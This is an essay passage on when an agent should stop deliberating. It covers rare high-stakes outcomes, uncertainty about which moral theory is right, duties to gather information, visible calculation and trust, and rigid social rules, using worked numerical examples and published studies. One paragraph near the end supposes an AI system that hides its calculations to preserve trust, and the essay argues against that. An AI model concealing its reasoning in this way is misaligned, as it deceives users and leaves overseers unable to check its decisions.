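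Gigerenzer does not claim that such rules are always good. In one of his examples, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland in 1942 ordered his men to massacre the Jews of a village but allowed them to step out if they did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of some 500 men did so at the time. Gigerenzer suggests that many of the others followed the rule "don't break ranks". The same rule can lead soldiers to protect one another, so its results depend on the situation.

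This is a good reason to change the situations in which people decide, for example by choosing better defaults. It works less well as an alternative to the value of computation. Explaining why the policemen should have thought again requires comparing what a moment's thought could have changed with what would have been lost by pausing. The comparison needs no precise numbers when lives are at stake and almost nothing is lost by thinking.

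### Small chances of huge stakes

The possibility of extreme outcomes can keep an agent thinking even when further thought almost never helps. Suppose the dispatcher again values crew A at 10 and crew B at 8. A look has a 0.5% chance of showing that B is worth 1,008, perhaps because it is the only crew that can reach a school bus in a river, and a 0.5% chance of showing that B is worth −992, perhaps because it would block the road for everyone else. Otherwise, B's value stays at 8.

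She gains from the look only if B turns out to be worth 1,008, so before costs it is worth

0.005 × (1,008 − 10) = 4.99.

A delay that loses 2.5 is therefore justified, although 99 looks in 100 reveal nothing. Over 200 such calls, looking would lose her 500 through delay, and she could expect to gain 998 on the one call where it mattered. A service would be wrong to drop the check because it "never finds anything".

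The weakness is that the answer depends on a probability she can hardly know. If the chance of each extreme is 0.25% instead of 0.5%, looking is worth 2.495 and she should not do it. In 1,000 past calls, she would expect about five cases worth 1,008 at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one, but either count could easily occur by chance at either rate. In the original example, B was equally likely to be worth 14 or 2, and a small error in the odds would rarely have changed her decision.

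The formula counts only what further thinking is likely to find, which answers the objection that someone can always imagine a greater disaster and so never has a reason to stop. If the look would detect the extreme cases only one time in ten, it is worth about 0.5, far too little to justify the delay. Most worrying about remote disasters has similarly little value, because the person has no way to discover whether they will happen. The argument for continuing is strong when a specific check exists, such as asking whether a patient is allergic to a drug.

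It also matters whether the agent must be neutral about risk. Maximizing expected value requires this, but Tarsney notes that many theorists think people may reasonably be more cautious or more adventurous. A weaker principle is to reject an option only if another is stochastically better, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. If the dispatcher acts now, she gets 10 for certain. If she looks, she has a 99.5% chance of getting 7.5 and a 0.5% chance of getting 1,005.5. Looking gives her a better chance of at least 1,000 but a worse chance of at least 10, so the weaker principle allows either choice. Her stopping point is then settled only once she adopts an attitude to risk.

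### Uncertainty about morality itself

An agent may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. Suppose the dispatcher could spend another minute finding out whether a patient had refused hospital treatment in writing. She is 90% confident that only health matters, and on that theory the minute has a net value of −0.5, because the delay does harm. She gives a 10% chance to a theory on which overriding a refusal is a serious wrong, and on that theory the minute has a net value of +8.

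If she weights each value by how likely the theory is to be correct, the minute is worth

0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 8 = +0.35

and she should continue. But nothing in the two theories may tell her how a unit of health compares with a unit of wrongful treatment. If she divides every value on the second theory by ten, it still ranks all her options in the same order, but the total becomes

0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.37

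and she should stop. Multiplying all the values together made no difference, but changing the scale of one theory can reverse the decision. Even halving the second theory's values would be enough.

She could avoid the comparison by acting only on the theory she thinks most likely, in which case she would stop. But she would also stop if the second theory had a 49% chance of being right and the minute could prevent a terrible wrong. Tarsney argues instead that the content of the theories can sometimes supply a common scale. For example, if two theories value a year of healthy life equally and differ only on whether promises also matter, that year is a natural unit for comparing them.

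If this doesn't settle the scale, Tarsney suggests treating it as one more uncertainty. The comparison is with Gerald, a utilitarian who cares about animals but doesn't know how strongly grasshoppers feel pain. He can average over the possible answers when he decides whether to develop a better antidepressant for people or a more humane pesticide. The dispatcher could similarly average over the possible scales. If she thinks the original scale and the scale divided by ten are equally likely, the second theory's average is 4.4, the total is −0.01, and she should stop.

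Averaging works only if she has a fixed unit. Suppose she gives the original scale a 60% chance and the other scale a 40% chance. Measured in the health theory's units, the minute is worth −0.5 on that theory and an average of 5.12 on the other, for a total of about +0.06. Measured in the refusal theory's units, it is worth 8 on that theory and an average of −2.3 on the health theory, for a total of −1.27. The health theory's average changes because the same loss of health is ten times larger when the unit is ten times smaller. She should continue under the first calculation and stop under the second, although her beliefs are the same in both.

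Tarsney answers that both theories are attempts to describe the same thing, how much reason there really is to choose an option, and that this provides a scale independent of both. If so, the decision-maker should state her uncertainty on that scale, and the contradiction disappears. But if she doubts that such a scale exists, she has to choose the unit herself, and that choice can determine when she stops deliberating.

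### The duty to find out

The formula requires that better outcomes be given higher numbers. Many moral theories consist mainly of duties, so it is less obvious how to calculate when a duty requires more thought. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs is poor advice, while a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help.

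Holly Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argued that some duty-based theories, on which a person's duties depend on what she believes, cannot explain why people should look for information at all. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, sets out Smith's example of Claire, a manager who has to lay off one employee. Justice requires her to choose the least productive one or, if she doesn't know who that is, the most recently hired. She knows Max was hired most recently, and she could find out who is least productive.

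It seems obvious that Claire should find out. But if she doesn't, her duty is to lay off Max, and she can fulfil it completely. If she finds out, she will have a different duty and can fulfil that one instead. A defender of the theory could say that the better-informed decision has a moral value of 12 and the other 11, so she should aim for 12.

Smith replies with the case of Devon, who is asked by one friend to look after a cat and by another to look after a goldfish. Either friend could easily find someone else. Breaking a promise about the cat would be worse, but that gives Devon no reason to promise to feed the cat rather than the fish. Smith concludes that keeping a promise adds no positive value, and that the same is true of any duty people create for themselves. Both of Claire's options then have a value of zero, and she gains nothing by finding out.

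Swenson answers that laying off Max without checking is regrettable, because Claire falls short of what justice would ideally require, while nothing is regrettable about feeding the goldfish. The better-informed layoff can therefore have a higher value without implying that Devon should prefer the cat.

This convincingly explains why Claire has a reason to look, but not how long she should spend looking. Swenson's principle ranks the two decisions but doesn't measure the difference in their values. A week's investigation with a downside of 3 would be worthwhile if those values were 12 and 2, but not if they were 12 and 11. Lee-Stronach (2020) argues in *The Problem of Ignorance* that duty-based theories can use decision theory to measure the moral importance of information, which would provide the missing amount. Someone would still have to specify how strong each duty is.

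Absolute prohibitions make this harder. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, then any thinking that lowers the chance of it even slightly has infinite value, and no finite harm from delay could justify stopping. Tarsney proposes instead that people should not choose an option with more than a 50% risk of breaking such a prohibition if a less risky option is available. Further thought would then matter mainly if it could move the risk past 50%, so the agent could stop. But this rule alone would not forbid an act with a 30% risk of killing someone. Many people who believe in absolute prohibitions would find that far too lenient.

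### One thought too many

Some people object to calculation even when it takes no time. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people from drowning, one of whom is his wife. Williams wrote that the man has "one thought too many" if he first reflects that she is his wife and that people in such situations may save their wives. She might reasonably hope he would simply save her.

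A consequentialist can reply that such thoughts have costs of their own, because other people care how a person decides. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, proposed an explanation based on a game in which one player can check how tempting it is to let a partner down before deciding whether to help. Suppose the temptation is usually small, but one time in ten it is large enough that he would give in if he knew about it. The partner gains 2 when he helps and loses 30 when he doesn't. If he always checks, the partner can expect

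0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2

and does better to leave. If he never checks and always helps, the partner can expect 2. A free look can therefore cost him the relationship, as long as the partner can see him take it. Like Hofstadter's button puzzle, this case falls outside Good's proof that free information can't hurt.

Experiments support part of this explanation. In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) found that people checked the cost of helping less often, and decided faster, when others could see how they decided. Those who helped without calculating were also more trustworthy. The researchers concluded that such behaviour is not merely a way to save mental effort.

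*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) repeated and extended this work. In its experiment on helping, a player with 10 pence could pay to help a stranger who had been cheated. The price was between nothing and 10 pence, and the player could check it first. A second player then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The researchers tripled that amount, and the first player chose what share to return. Helpers who hadn't checked the price were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that the second player trusted them more was mixed.

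In these experiments, people checked what helping would cost them. When Engeler and Raihani let people check how much their help would benefit the other person, the results were also mixed, and deliberation had a larger effect on how others saw those who did not help. A dispatcher who checks a route for the patient's sake may not lose anyone's trust. The evidence is therefore a reason to avoid visibly calculating one's own interests, but a much weaker reason to avoid calculating what would help others most.

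People seem wary of AI systems that weigh consequences. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports research by Myers and Everett (2025) in which people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than humans and trusted them less for it. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted human advisers more than AI, especially when the advice was utilitarian, but they still moved their judgements toward the AI's advice.

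A developer could measure such losses of trust and weigh them against the benefits of thinking. But the loss depends on whether anyone finds out, so a system that counted only lost trust would have a reason to hide its calculations, which would make it less trustworthy. The developer could give a consistent consequentialist answer by counting the long-run harm of concealment, or by choosing a general policy of openness because it has the best results overall. Williams's objection would remain, because the husband would still have one thought too many if nobody learned of it.

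### Rules that leave no room for weighing

A fixed rule can also be better than case-by-case judgement because other people may exploit the flexibility. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two roommates. If each cleans whenever it seems fair, one can claim to be overwhelmed with work when she just feels lazy. A rule that she must clean every Sunday removes that excuse, though she will sometimes have to clean when she is ill.

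In their mathematical model, people decide whether to contribute to a shared project, and others then decide whether to trust them. Suppose contributing costs 0.5, being trusted next time is worth 2, and 40% of those who are merely lazy can pass off their laziness as hardship. Under a rigid rule, anyone who fails to contribute loses the next partner's trust. It pays to contribute for anyone who values the next round at least

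0.5 / 2 = 25%

as much as the present one. Under a flexible rule, people who are merely lazy lose that trust only 60% of the time, so the threshold rises to

0.5 / (0.6 × 2) ≈ 42%.

People who fall between 25% and 42% contribute only under the rigid rule. But under that rule, some people will contribute even in real hardship, when doing so hurts them more than it helps everyone else. The model implies that flexible rules suit families and close friends, while rigid rules suit strangers who can't check one another's excuses.

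This is a stronger argument for fixed rules than the shortage of time, because it would apply even if everyone could calculate instantly. A consequentialist can also accept it, since the model compares rules by their results. The group should weigh consequences when it chooses the rule, and its members should weigh them less afterwards.

Some objections are harder to fit into the formula. Agrawal and Danks mention that one can redescribe a duty as a kind of consequence, for example by counting a broken promise as a bad outcome, and then work out how a limited agent should decide. A developer could do the same for the husband by adding a penalty for stopping to think. Thorstad regards the claim that almost any moral theory can be rewritten this way as trivial. This case shows why, since a developer can make the formula match any view about when to stop by setting a large enough penalty. If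 the penalty comes from measured harm, such as lost trust, the stopping point follows from the facts and the agent's aims. But if the developer chose it because the husband obviously shouldn't stop to think, the formula only repeats a judgement the developer had already made.
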